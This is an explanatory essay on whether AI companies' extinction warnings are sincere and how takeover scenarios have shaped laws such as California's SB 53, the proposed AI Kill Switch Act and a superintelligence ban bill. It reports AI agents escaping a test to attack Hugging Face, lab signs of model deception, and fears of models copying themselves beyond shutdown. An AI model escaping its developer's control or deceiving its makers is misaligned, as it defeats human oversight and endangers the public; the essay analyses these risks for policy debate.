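Some employees have given up good jobs over the danger. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, warned that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives". According to The State of AI, he had joined earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving ahead.

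In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public letter asking for the right to warn people about AI's risks without retaliation. They listed human extinction among those risks and wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. The signatories held both concerns, which critics often treat as opposing positions.

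Most of the worried employees stay, which Burneko takes as a sign that their consciences trouble them only to a limited extent. An employee who thinks the company will build dangerous AI with or without them may reasonably hope to do more good by staying, though that belief is also very convenient for someone who owns shares. Resignations are therefore good evidence that the people who resign are sincere, but decisions that cost a company money are better evidence about the company.

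In late September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model after poor results in safety tests, and Altman indicated that the company would not go public while safety risks were mounting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Both delays were potentially expensive. But OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems, and releasing a model likely to do so again could have led to lawsuits and lost customers, so ordinary business caution would explain holding back the model almost as well as fear of extinction.

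Anthropic accepted a different loss when it refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that Trump responded in February by directing all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The dispute shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up important customers for a principle, although this one was not about superintelligence.

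Anthropic's spending is harder to reconcile with its warnings. Hindustan Times reports that about 6 percent of the computing power for the company's AI research went to safety work during a sample week in July. That seems low for a company whose chief executive sees at least a 10 percent chance that AI destroys humanity. One week is a small sample, and safety researchers may need more people rather than more chips, but the company's prospectus doesn't give its total spending on safety, which would settle the question.

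On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems, taking as long as is necessary", and not to bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Amodei's promise will conflict with the approach Mowshowitz described when Anthropic has doubts about a model and a competitor does not.

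Amodei and his co-founders jointly control a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes, as Hiltzik explains in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Outside shareholders therefore cannot force Amodei to break his promise or to keep it. If Anthropic races ahead with a model it considers unsafe, its founders won't be able to blame those shareholders for the decision.

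### Why a motive does not settle whether a warning is true

A company that sells smoke alarms profits when people fear fires, but houses still burn down, and people can learn how dangerous fires are by studying them. A financial motive is a reason to give a claim less weight on its own and to check it against independent evidence.

How much a company's self-interest weakens its warning as evidence depends on how likely it would be to give the warning if the danger weren't real. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that a certain danger is real. If an executive would warn about it 90 percent of the time whether or not it was real, your estimate should stay at 10 percent after he warns you. If he would warn 90 percent of the time when the danger was real and 45 percent of the time when it wasn't, your estimate should rise to about 18 percent. A warning should lower your estimate only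 if you think executives are more likely to warn about a danger when it isn't real than when it is.

Tobacco companies played down the harm their products did, and people rightly distrusted their reassurances. When a company admits that its product may be dangerous, people usually find it more credible, because the admission seems to go against the company's interest. AI executives' warnings would lose that extra credibility if they worked as advertising. The evidence that fear of extinction sells AI is thin, so the warnings deserve a little weight, but much less than test results or incidents that outsiders can examine.

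People who have no shares in AI companies, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, have given the same warning. They could be wrong, but nobody can explain their warnings as an attempt to sell Claude or ChatGPT.

A company's motives also matter more in judging the remedies it proposes than in judging its factual claims. A legislator can accept Amodei's view of the danger and reject his draft bill. Timothy Noah (2026) takes roughly this position on regulation in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*. He calls Trump a fool for saying that no rules are needed, but he does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply them.

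### Whether the warnings started the race

A 2025 essay in the political magazine Palladium argues that the people who warned about superintelligence were sincere, but helped to create what they feared. According to the essay, they inspired OpenAI and other leading laboratories by persuading software entrepreneurs that superintelligence was achievable and immensely powerful. The essay predicts that they will now have the same effect on governments, because a government convinced that AI will decide humanity's future will develop it for military purposes rather than shut it down.

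The history of the companies gives the first part of this argument a good deal of support. Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about DeepMind and its co-founder Demis Hassabis, told Mounk in an interview for Persuasion that several leading companies began with fears about safety:

- Hassabis and Shane Legg, the scientific founders of DeepMind, met at a lecture on safety. They started the company in 2010.
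- Musk had been frightened of AI since about 2012, when he first met Hassabis. In 2015 he and Altman discussed founding OpenAI as a more responsible alternative to DeepMind.
- In 2021, a group that thought OpenAI was not safe enough left it and founded Anthropic.
- Musk later started xAI, after years of public warnings about existential risk.

Mallaby calls this "a competitive safety thing". Each new company was supposed to make the others less dangerous, but it also gave them another rival. He explains the founders' behaviour as a larger version of what everyone does, since people are both excited and scared by technology and usually go ahead. That is believable as psychology, but it doesn't justify the decision. Drivers mostly risk harming themselves and a few others, while the founders think they may be endangering everyone.

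The founders' accounts of their own motives may also be too flattering. A promise of safety helps a new company recruit idealistic researchers, and some founders surely also wanted fame, money or the pleasure of discovery. Whatever their motives, a story about danger brought them people and money, as Palladium's argument requires. This is the best evidence that warnings can work as advertising, even if nobody intended them to.

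Whether the race would have happened anyway is a separate question. Anthropic would almost certainly not exist without the dispute over safety at OpenAI. OpenAI might not exist without Musk's fear that Google, which bought DeepMind in 2014, would control AI. DeepMind is more likely to have been founded anyway, because Hassabis was fascinated by intelligence and might have found another partner at another lecture.

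The technology depended much less on these fears. Google started a deep-learning group, Google Brain, in 2011. In 2012, Hinton and two of his students showed that large neural networks recognised images far better than older methods, and technology companies competed to hire people who could build them. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Better chips and the profits from search and advertising would have supported this work even if nobody had heard of superintelligence.

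Safety fears probably affected the speed of the AI race and who took part in it more than its outcome. OpenAI bet unusually early on training ever larger language models, and when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, its competitors hurried to respond. Without OpenAI, Google might have waited longer to release its own chatbots. The race might have begun a few years later, with Google and Meta in front, but nobody can say how much earlier it began because of the warnings.

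Palladium's prediction about governments has the same weakness as its account of the companies. Officials who hear that AI could overpower humanity may indeed want it for their own side. But armies also have reason to want software that can break into an enemy's computers, and they can see it working without reading warnings about superintelligence.

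## When scenarios have changed government policy

Scenarios about dangerous AI have led governments to set up institutes, tests and international talks, and in California they shaped a binding law. They have had much less effect on federal law in the United States. The federal government paid serious attention only after AI models became good at finding security flaws and OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law to keep the most powerful models under control.

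### A test for influence

Officials often mention a frightening story to defend something they wanted to do anyway. To count as an influence on a measure, a scenario should meet three conditions:

- The people who decided on the measure knew the scenario beforehand.
- Some specific part of the scenario appears in the measure.
- No rival cause, such as an incident, a test result or lobbying, explains the measure as well.

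The third condition is the hardest to check, because different causes may explain different parts of a measure. Suppose engineers design a barrier against a severe flood they have imagined, and the town builds it ten years later, a month after a smaller, real flood. The town built the barrier then because of the real flood, but at a height chosen for the imagined one.

### Two presidents and two films

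In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a teenager looking for computer games dials into the military computer that controls America's missiles. He starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war, and the computer nearly launches the missiles. Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David the day after it opened, according to *Dark Territory*, a 2016 history of cyberwar by the journalist Fred Kaplan. A few days later, Reagan described the plot to advisers and members of Congress and asked General John Vessey, the country's highest-ranking military officer, whether this could really happen. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought.

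In September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a computer security directive that gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading role in protecting government computers. Reagan clearly knew the story of the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer. The directive deals with break-ins like that one, but not with the film's other danger, a machine in charge of nuclear weapons.

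The directive had other causes too. The computer scientist Willis Ware, who later advised the film's writers, had warned about the security of shared computers in 1967. In the summer of 1983, young hackers from Milwaukee broke into dozens of systems, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Specialists would probably have obtained a similar directive eventually, but the film led a president to ask the question and so very likely brought the directive forward.

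The evidence that *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* influenced Joe Biden's AI policy is weaker. In the film, released in July 2023, a rogue AI called the Entity tricks a submarine crew into sinking their own vessel. Bruce Reed, then deputy White House chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he and Biden had watched it at Camp David. If Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, Reed said, he "saw plenty more to worry about".

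Biden signed his executive order on AI that October. It required companies to tell the government the results of safety tests on their most powerful models, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. But Biden had many other reasons to act. His staff had met the heads of the main AI companies in May, and he had seen fake images of himself and heard how software can clone a voice. Although Reed's story is good evidence that Biden watched the film, it is poor evidence that the film changed the order, because nothing in the order can be traced to the film rather than to these other influences.

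### The extinction statement and Bletchley

The extinction statement of May 2023 lent the support of its famous signatories to scenarios that other people had described. It was a single sentence and not itself a scenario, because it did not describe how AI would cause extinction.

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic a few days before the statement appeared, and the government's account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. When the statement came out, he said the government was looking at the issue very carefully. About a week later he announced an international summit on AI safety. In a speech shortly before the summit, he quoted the statement, said that in extreme cases humanity might lose control of a superintelligence, and announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models.

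The scenarios also appear in the summit's Bletchley Declaration, which the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed in November 2023. The declaration warned of "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models and of problems in keeping them under control.

No AI accident had forced Sunak to act. ChatGPT had made AI a political subject, and he wanted Britain to be a centre of the industry, but these were equally good reasons to hold a trade fair or a meeting about jobs. Public opinion explains little. The share of Britons who put AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7 percent in 2022 to 17 percent in 2023, according to YouGov polls cited by the magazine New Humanist, but most people still named other dangers.

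In April, a month before the statement, the government had already promised £100 million for the taskforce on advanced AI that became the institute. The warnings as a whole, which had been growing since the winter, therefore deserve more credit than the one-sentence statement. Bletchley is still the best example of scenarios changing what a national government did.

The change mostly affected research and diplomacy. Parliament did not create the institute by law, and the institute's findings are recommendations. Companies let it test their models voluntarily. In 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on crime and national security rather than bias and free speech.

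### California's vetoed bill and its successor

SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, addressed harms much closer to those in the scenarios than to any actual accident. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it with the backing of the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that had organised the extinction statement. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, and to take reasonable care to prevent them from causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The harms it listed included some that a model might cause while acting with little human supervision.

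In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but said that rules should be based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He then asked a group of experts to advise him. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed a successor, SB 53. It mainly requires AI developers to publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. The law does not require a shutdown switch, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation.

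SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It lists a model evading the control of its developer or user as one way this could happen. Anthropic's 2026 draft of a federal bill contains the same two figures, so the company probably took them from existing law, though its critics suspect it invented a threshold to suit itself.

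When Newsom signed SB 53, no AI had come close to escaping its developer and harming 50 people. Laboratory tests had shown some signs of deception, but they don't explain why the law uses a definition built around mass death. Industry lobbying explains why the law is weaker than the bill Newsom vetoed. SB 53 therefore meets all three conditions and is the clearest example of a scenario written into binding American law. Other states followed with similar laws. Mother Jones reports that New York's will take effect in 2027, and that Illinois passed one in July 2026 that requires outside audits from 2028.

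### J. D. Vance and *AI 2027*

In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo about *AI 2027* in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Six days later the *Times* released *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), an interview Douthat had recorded with the vice president in Rome. Vance said in it that he had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest. He did not give its title, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*.

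Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. Some readers of *AI 2027* were encouraged that a vice president would discuss a pause at all. Others thought the scenario had failed, because he turned at once to the arms race. In the scenario's worse ending, a committee keeps using a dangerous model because it fears losing that race to China.

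The administration's policy did not change in the direction the scenario's writers wanted. Two months after the interview, the administration published its AI Action Plan, which favoured lighter regulation. In December 2025 Trump signed an order intended to limit state AI laws. The Action Plan did call for research into how AI systems work and how to control them, which Kokotajlo would welcome, but researchers had been asking for such work for years.

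Vance has continued to sound more uneasy about AI than his government. In September 2026, when a Christian podcaster asked him about the end times, he spoke of a "really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). This is different from worrying that an AI will deceive its makers. *AI 2027* reached Vance but, as far as anyone can tell, did not change government policy.

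### The June order on testing models

The administration that issued the June 2026 executive order on voluntary testing had mostly ignored such scenarios until Mythos changed officials' minds. Mother Jones reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who has since joined OpenAI, wrote in June that some officials had spent a year "singing a lullaby" about the risks of frontier AI.

The order deals with the cyber capabilities that had alarmed them, and nothing in its known contents depends on a belief in superintelligence. The capability result explains both the order's timing and its subject, so by the test used here, the order is not a case of scenarios influencing policy.

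Lobbying explains much of the order's weakness. David Sacks delayed it, and The Spokesman-Review reported that Elon Musk also spoke to Trump about it by phone. Sanger and Volz point out in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that the order exempts open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. By August the administration had a framework for the tests but had not published it. Critics told Mother Jones that the supposedly voluntary system works like a secret licence, because companies cannot know what standard the government will apply.

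### Bills on shutdown and audits

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The incident explains the bill's timing. Lieu said the bill was meant for a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails", according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

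Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would make companies keep the ability to slow down or stop their most powerful AI systems. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting other officials, and a company that defied an emergency order could have to pay $20 million a day.

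The bill might not apply to the attack that prompted it. An incident is reportable only if it happens outside structured testing and involves a system that the company offers to third parties. The attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could argue that Hugging Face was outside the test, but OpenAI could still argue that the bill does not cover an unreleased model.

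The bill better fits an older scenario, in which a widely used system does something dangerous and its makers have to switch it off. Its text uses the phrase "loss-of-control scenario", and SB 1047 had contained a shutdown duty two years earlier. The sponsors probably had much of the bill ready, since two days is a very short time to draft one, though they may just have written in a hurry. The incident seems to have prompted them to introduce the bill, but much of its content seems to come from the older scenario.

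A shutdown power also works only if companies can use it. Stephen Casper, who studies AI safety at the Harvard Kennedy School, told Mother Jones that he knew of no company that had held anything like a fire drill. He also fears that within months a model might copy itself to other people's servers, where its developer could not shut it down.

The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, goes further. Independent experts would check whether companies follow their own safety plans and warn the secretary of commerce of a catastrophic risk. The secretary could then stop the use of a model. The bill grew out of a June draft that predates the attack on Hugging Face. Before OpenAI disclosed anything about the attack, Senator Mark Warner had also proposed compulsory testing by the NSA. These proposals cannot have begun as reactions to the incident, though Mythos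 had already alarmed legislators by then.

Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Politico report that the new version would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, the process behind I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. Companies have reported that AI does a growing share of their research, which gives Trahan a reason to ask for audits. But the danger she wants auditors to look for, runaway improvement, so far exists only in the scenario.

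Neither bill was close to becoming law by early December. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. Trahan had published an outline of her changes to the other bill but no text, and Obernolte had not agreed to them. The original bill would stop states from adding their own requirements for audits and incident reports, so California's law, the best example of a scenario's influence, could lose much of its force. Trahan's version would override only weaker state laws, so California's could survive.

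### Amodei's call and the White House accord

After a summer of incidents, Amodei published an essay on 12 September asking the whole industry to slow down. More than 1,300 computer scientists had just made a similar appeal in a letter that deliberately echoed Albert Einstein's warning to President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. Musk and Altman quickly supported Amodei. Sanger and Volz wrote in the following days that there was "almost no substantive response" in Washington. Sacks had already dismissed the warnings of Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just left Anthropic, as a media operation "designed to scare the public".

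Later that month Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety and allows for future regulation. AP describes its measures as largely voluntary.

Amodei's essay does not pass the test, although the accord followed within three weeks and he signed it. He had asked for slower development, but the accord's main measure was auditing, which the leading companies had already been recommending in August. The incidents, an approaching election and the companies' own preferences explain the accord at least as well as any story about superintelligence. His call may have helped bring the parties together.

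### The dialogue with China

In late September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Despite the name, it covers AI in general. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

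The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" involving AI, but in the same sentence he referred to "major military actions", a narrower promise that would leave smaller operations to machines (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xi called for cooperation against AI's safety risks so that it "always remains under human control" (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

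The evidence does not show that scenarios determined what the two governments agreed, though they may have made both readier to talk. Human control is the central concern of the scenarios about superintelligence, and the plot of *WarGames* is about a machine that starts a war by itself. But generals have their own reasons to keep people in command, since even a system with no intelligence could start a war by misreading a radar signal. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The alert channel fits the summer's incidents better than it fits any scenario.

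The results are also modest so far. Neither country has accepted limits on how powerful its AI may become. The United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Why alarm has produced so little federal law

On 10 September, when a reporter asked Trump whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction, he answered "No, I don't have any". He worried instead that the United States might not "win AI". The same month, he told an audience in Los Angeles by phone that robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

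Michael Garcia, who left the government's cybersecurity agency in June, told Sanger and Volz that officials feared getting ahead of the president. He said that technology executives who heard of a possible new policy would phone Trump to complain, and that the policy would then be changed or dropped. If he is right, the president's disbelief kept some officials who took the scenarios seriously from acting on them.

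Trump has softened a little on AI regulation since his party lost the midterm elections. In a television interview in November he said "I don't mind guardrails" and that he was willing to work with Democrats, but he rejected rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (bdnews24's *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)). He did not say which guardrails he would accept.

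The race with China is a more serious argument against slowing AI development than the claim that AI risk is a hoax. Someone sure that AI is dangerous can still oppose the United States slowing down alone, because a rival might then build the most advanced models. Sebastian Mallaby says in *The AI Trilemma* that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these aims partly conflict. But the race argument assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it. If nobody can control it, winning the race offers no protection, and the race becomes a reason to seek an agreement with China.

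People who warn officials about AI have long feared that the warning would backfire. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, two physicists who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, began briefing the American government in the early 2020s. On Liron Shapira's podcast, Jeremie Harris said that staff at Open Philanthropy, then the main funder of AI safety work, had told them not to. The staff feared that officials would hear how powerful AI might become, ignore the danger and start a Manhattan Project to build it. Einstein's letter warning Roosevelt about the bomb had roughly that effect, since the government eventually responded by building one.

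The Harrises went ahead and found that officials mostly thought the idea far-fetched but worth worrying about if AI kept improving. In 2024 they published an assessment of catastrophic AI risk that the government had commissioned. Its proposals included a legal limit on the computing power used to train a model, which Congress has not adopted. So officials had heard the scenarios in some detail years before they acted on AI's cyber capabilities.

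Congress has its own obstacles. No single committee is responsible for AI, because it affects jobs, the military and much else. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel because they want to keep their own powers, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. Members disagree about whether federal rules should replace state laws, and some Republicans dislike any regulation. Before the elections, many legislators preferred to wait. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* predicted they would see how much voters cared, then enter 2027 convinced they had to act.

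In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. But the poll combined the two subjects, and a voter angry about electricity bills may have no opinion on superintelligence. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that many were concerned about the data centres themselves.

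In January Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will still need some Republican votes to pass most bills, because it takes 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety, but that is far short of a veto-proof majority. A law that Trump can describe as his own guardrails has much better prospects.

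### Whether fear makes bad law

Some people think Congress's slowness is fortunate. New Humanist warns that fear can "harden law into tyranny" when democracies resort to emergency powers and later find that the danger was smaller than they thought. Peter Thiel, an investor who owns shares in companies that AI rules would affect, made a similar complaint about such rules early on.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney held that the government had to act on even a 1 percent chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon. That reasoning helped justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq over weapons that inspectors never found. Reagan's directive after *WarGames* went too far for Congress, which worried about an intelligence agency supervising civilian computers. In 1987 it passed a law that made a standards agency responsible for protecting most civilian government systems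 instead.

New Humanist proposes that new AI laws should be carefully made, publicly debated, open to challenge, limited in scope and reversible. The European Union's AI Act does well on most of these, but it has no date on which its rules expire unless legislators renew them. The Kill Switch Act is limited in scope because its thresholds cover only a few companies. A power to switch off a product that millions of people use would still be easy to abuse. The risk of abuse would depend largely on how quickly a company could appeal to a court and whether the power lapsed after a few years.

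People who fear superintelligence reply that there may not be time for slow lawmaking. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, told New Humanist that the world had decades to respond to climate change but may not have that long with AI. Ben Buchanan, of Johns Hopkins University, told Sanger and Volz that when progress is this fast, a government can act only "too early or too late". But urgency is a poor excuse for giving governments vague powers, and governments that overreached have often used it.

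A better reply is that a government can use power arbitrarily even without a law. The administration already tests models by standards it has not published, and a company that displeases it has no statute to rely on. If a deadly accident happens before rules exist, a frightened government will improvise them within days. A narrow law that Congress has debated beforehand is less likely to be oppressive. This argument supports shutdown plans, audits and incident reports much more than sweeping or permanent restrictions.

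### The force of scenarios and of incidents

Incidents and capability results have moved officials in Washington faster than scenarios have, because they give officials a victim, a company and a failure to correct. Years of briefings about future AI had not improved the prospects for a safety bill. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, told Mother Jones that its chances improved over the summer as policymakers learned what Mythos-class models could do.

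But incidents have not been enough either. Trump called the danger a hoax two months after the attack on Hugging Face. The attack killed nobody, and a sceptic can treat it as a badly secured test. Officials also interpret such events through the stories they already know. Someone who has never heard of AI escaping control will probably see an ordinary hack and ask for better passwords, while someone who has read *AI 2027* may ask whether the developer could have stopped its agents.

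The Harrises expect the decisive event to be an "AI Chernobyl", an accident with a large death toll that frightens Trump and Xi into a deal. Jeremie Harris's example is a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million. He thinks a formal treaty has no chance because the Senate would have to ratify it, and he wants the government to start preparing ways to check and enforce a less formal agreement. After the nuclear accident at Chernobyl in April 1986, governments had already adopted a convention by September that obliges them to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries.

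Harris's power cut is itself a fairly extreme scenario, but it has a sensible use. If politicians act only after an accident, they will use whatever proposals are ready, and those have to come from people who imagined the accident beforehand. Waiting for an accident can work for smaller disasters, though it means accepting terrible harm, but it is useless against extinction because nobody would be left to learn from it.

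The new Congress will be a harder test of whether scenarios can change policy without an accident. If it requires audits of recursive self-improvement before any AI has improved itself out of human control, and Trump signs the bill, a scenario will have shaped binding federal law for the first time. If the bill passes only after another serious break-in, and without its section on self-improvement, the break-in will deserve most of the credit.

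## Superintelligence as a term in bills and official documents

On 22 September 2026 President Trump announced that government documents would use "super intelligence" for all AI, including chatbots. The next day Sanders and Casar presented a bill that uses "artificial superintelligence" for a hypothetical machine and would ban anyone from building it. Their bill shows how hard it is to outlaw something before it exists. Trump's renaming makes the argument about such a law harder to follow, although there is little evidence so far that it has confused anyone.

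### Calls for a prohibition

In October 2025, well before anyone had drafted a ban, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could build it safely and keep control of it, and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the call. A March 2026 draft bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quotes the statement among the reasons to stop building AI data centres.

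A public appeal can define its terms loosely, but a court would need to know who decides whether scientists agree, how to measure public support and, most importantly, which systems count as superintelligence.

The same draft quotes a 2023 open letter that did offer a measure. The letter asked laboratories to pause training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Engineers could tell roughly which projects that covered. A permanent rule with that threshold would be outdated, because many ordinary products now outperform GPT-4. The draft bill itself proposed a moratorium on data centres, which inspectors can find easily, but this would also stop those that only run existing chatbots.

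Andrea Miotti, founder of the advocacy group ControlAI, leads a campaign for an international treaty against superintelligence. A treaty would answer the objection that a country which stops alone hands the lead to its rivals. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. But rival governments need a definition of superintelligence that they can check in each other's laboratories. Inspectors may be able to count chips or measure electricity use, but they have no instrument for detecting superintelligence.

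### What Sanders and Casar would ban

Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, before releasing its full text (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). The definition of superintelligence became narrower before he introduced the bill. The first version, given in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, covered AI able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as AI that somebody could easily modify to reach that level.

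The sponsors' release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that either outperforms people at cognitive work "across most domains" or has "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity". An AI able to overthrow the federal government would meet the second condition. AI that only equals people fell under the first version but does not meet the performance test in the second version.

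The bill would restrict three groups of systems:

- **Superintelligence.** Nobody could develop, deploy, own or fund it, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong news report.
- **Systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics".** These include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, evading shutdown, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and improving themselves. The sponsors would ban these systems too.
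- **Advanced AI systems.** These are systems that developers train with at least 10²⁵ operations, the individual calculations that a computer performs. Companies would have to stop training, modifying or fine-tuning them until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules.

Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that, after the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before release.

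Executives and other decision-makers who recklessly broke certain rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and so could people acting outside any company. Employees who did not make the decisions could face a 10-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its assets and its right to exist, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". They compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a software blogger's analysis (Ganglani, 2026), contrasts these penalties with the European Union's AI Act, which relies on fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. An executive cannot treat prison as a business expense, the way a large company can treat a fine.

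Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Scholz, who was speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

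Congress has not voted on either version. The Senate bill, S. 5493, went to the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee, and the House bill, H.R. 10538, to the Oversight and Government Reform Committee. Both will expire when the session ends on 3 January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, helped to introduce the House bill. On 4 November, the day after her party won both chambers, she wrote that a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence should be at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1" (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). Sanders repeated the demand in the Senate in December. On 30 November, Altman called for limits on superintelligence, which, unlike a ban, could permit some forms of it. Anyone drafting a law to ban or limit superintelligence would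 have to measure how smart a machine is compared with people.

### Choosing something to measure

According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the bill gives a new department the task of supervising "the destruction of artificial superintelligence". If a superintelligence could overpower humanity, officials might be too late to destroy it. A ban has to take effect before such a system exists, so legislators must base it on something they can observe at that stage.

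A major advantage of training compute, the number of operations a developer uses to train a model, is that people can estimate it before training starts. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, ten thousand of them need about 29 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. That many chips are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a few suppliers, so a government has a reasonable chance of noticing them.

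Compute is a poor measure of what the finished model can do, though. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years, and a fixed threshold would miss it. Cheaper chips would also let more companies reach 10²⁵ with models that nobody considers unusually dangerous. The House bill would have the department's secretary adjust the figure every year, which is sensible, but the secretary would still need evidence other than compute to choose the new figure.

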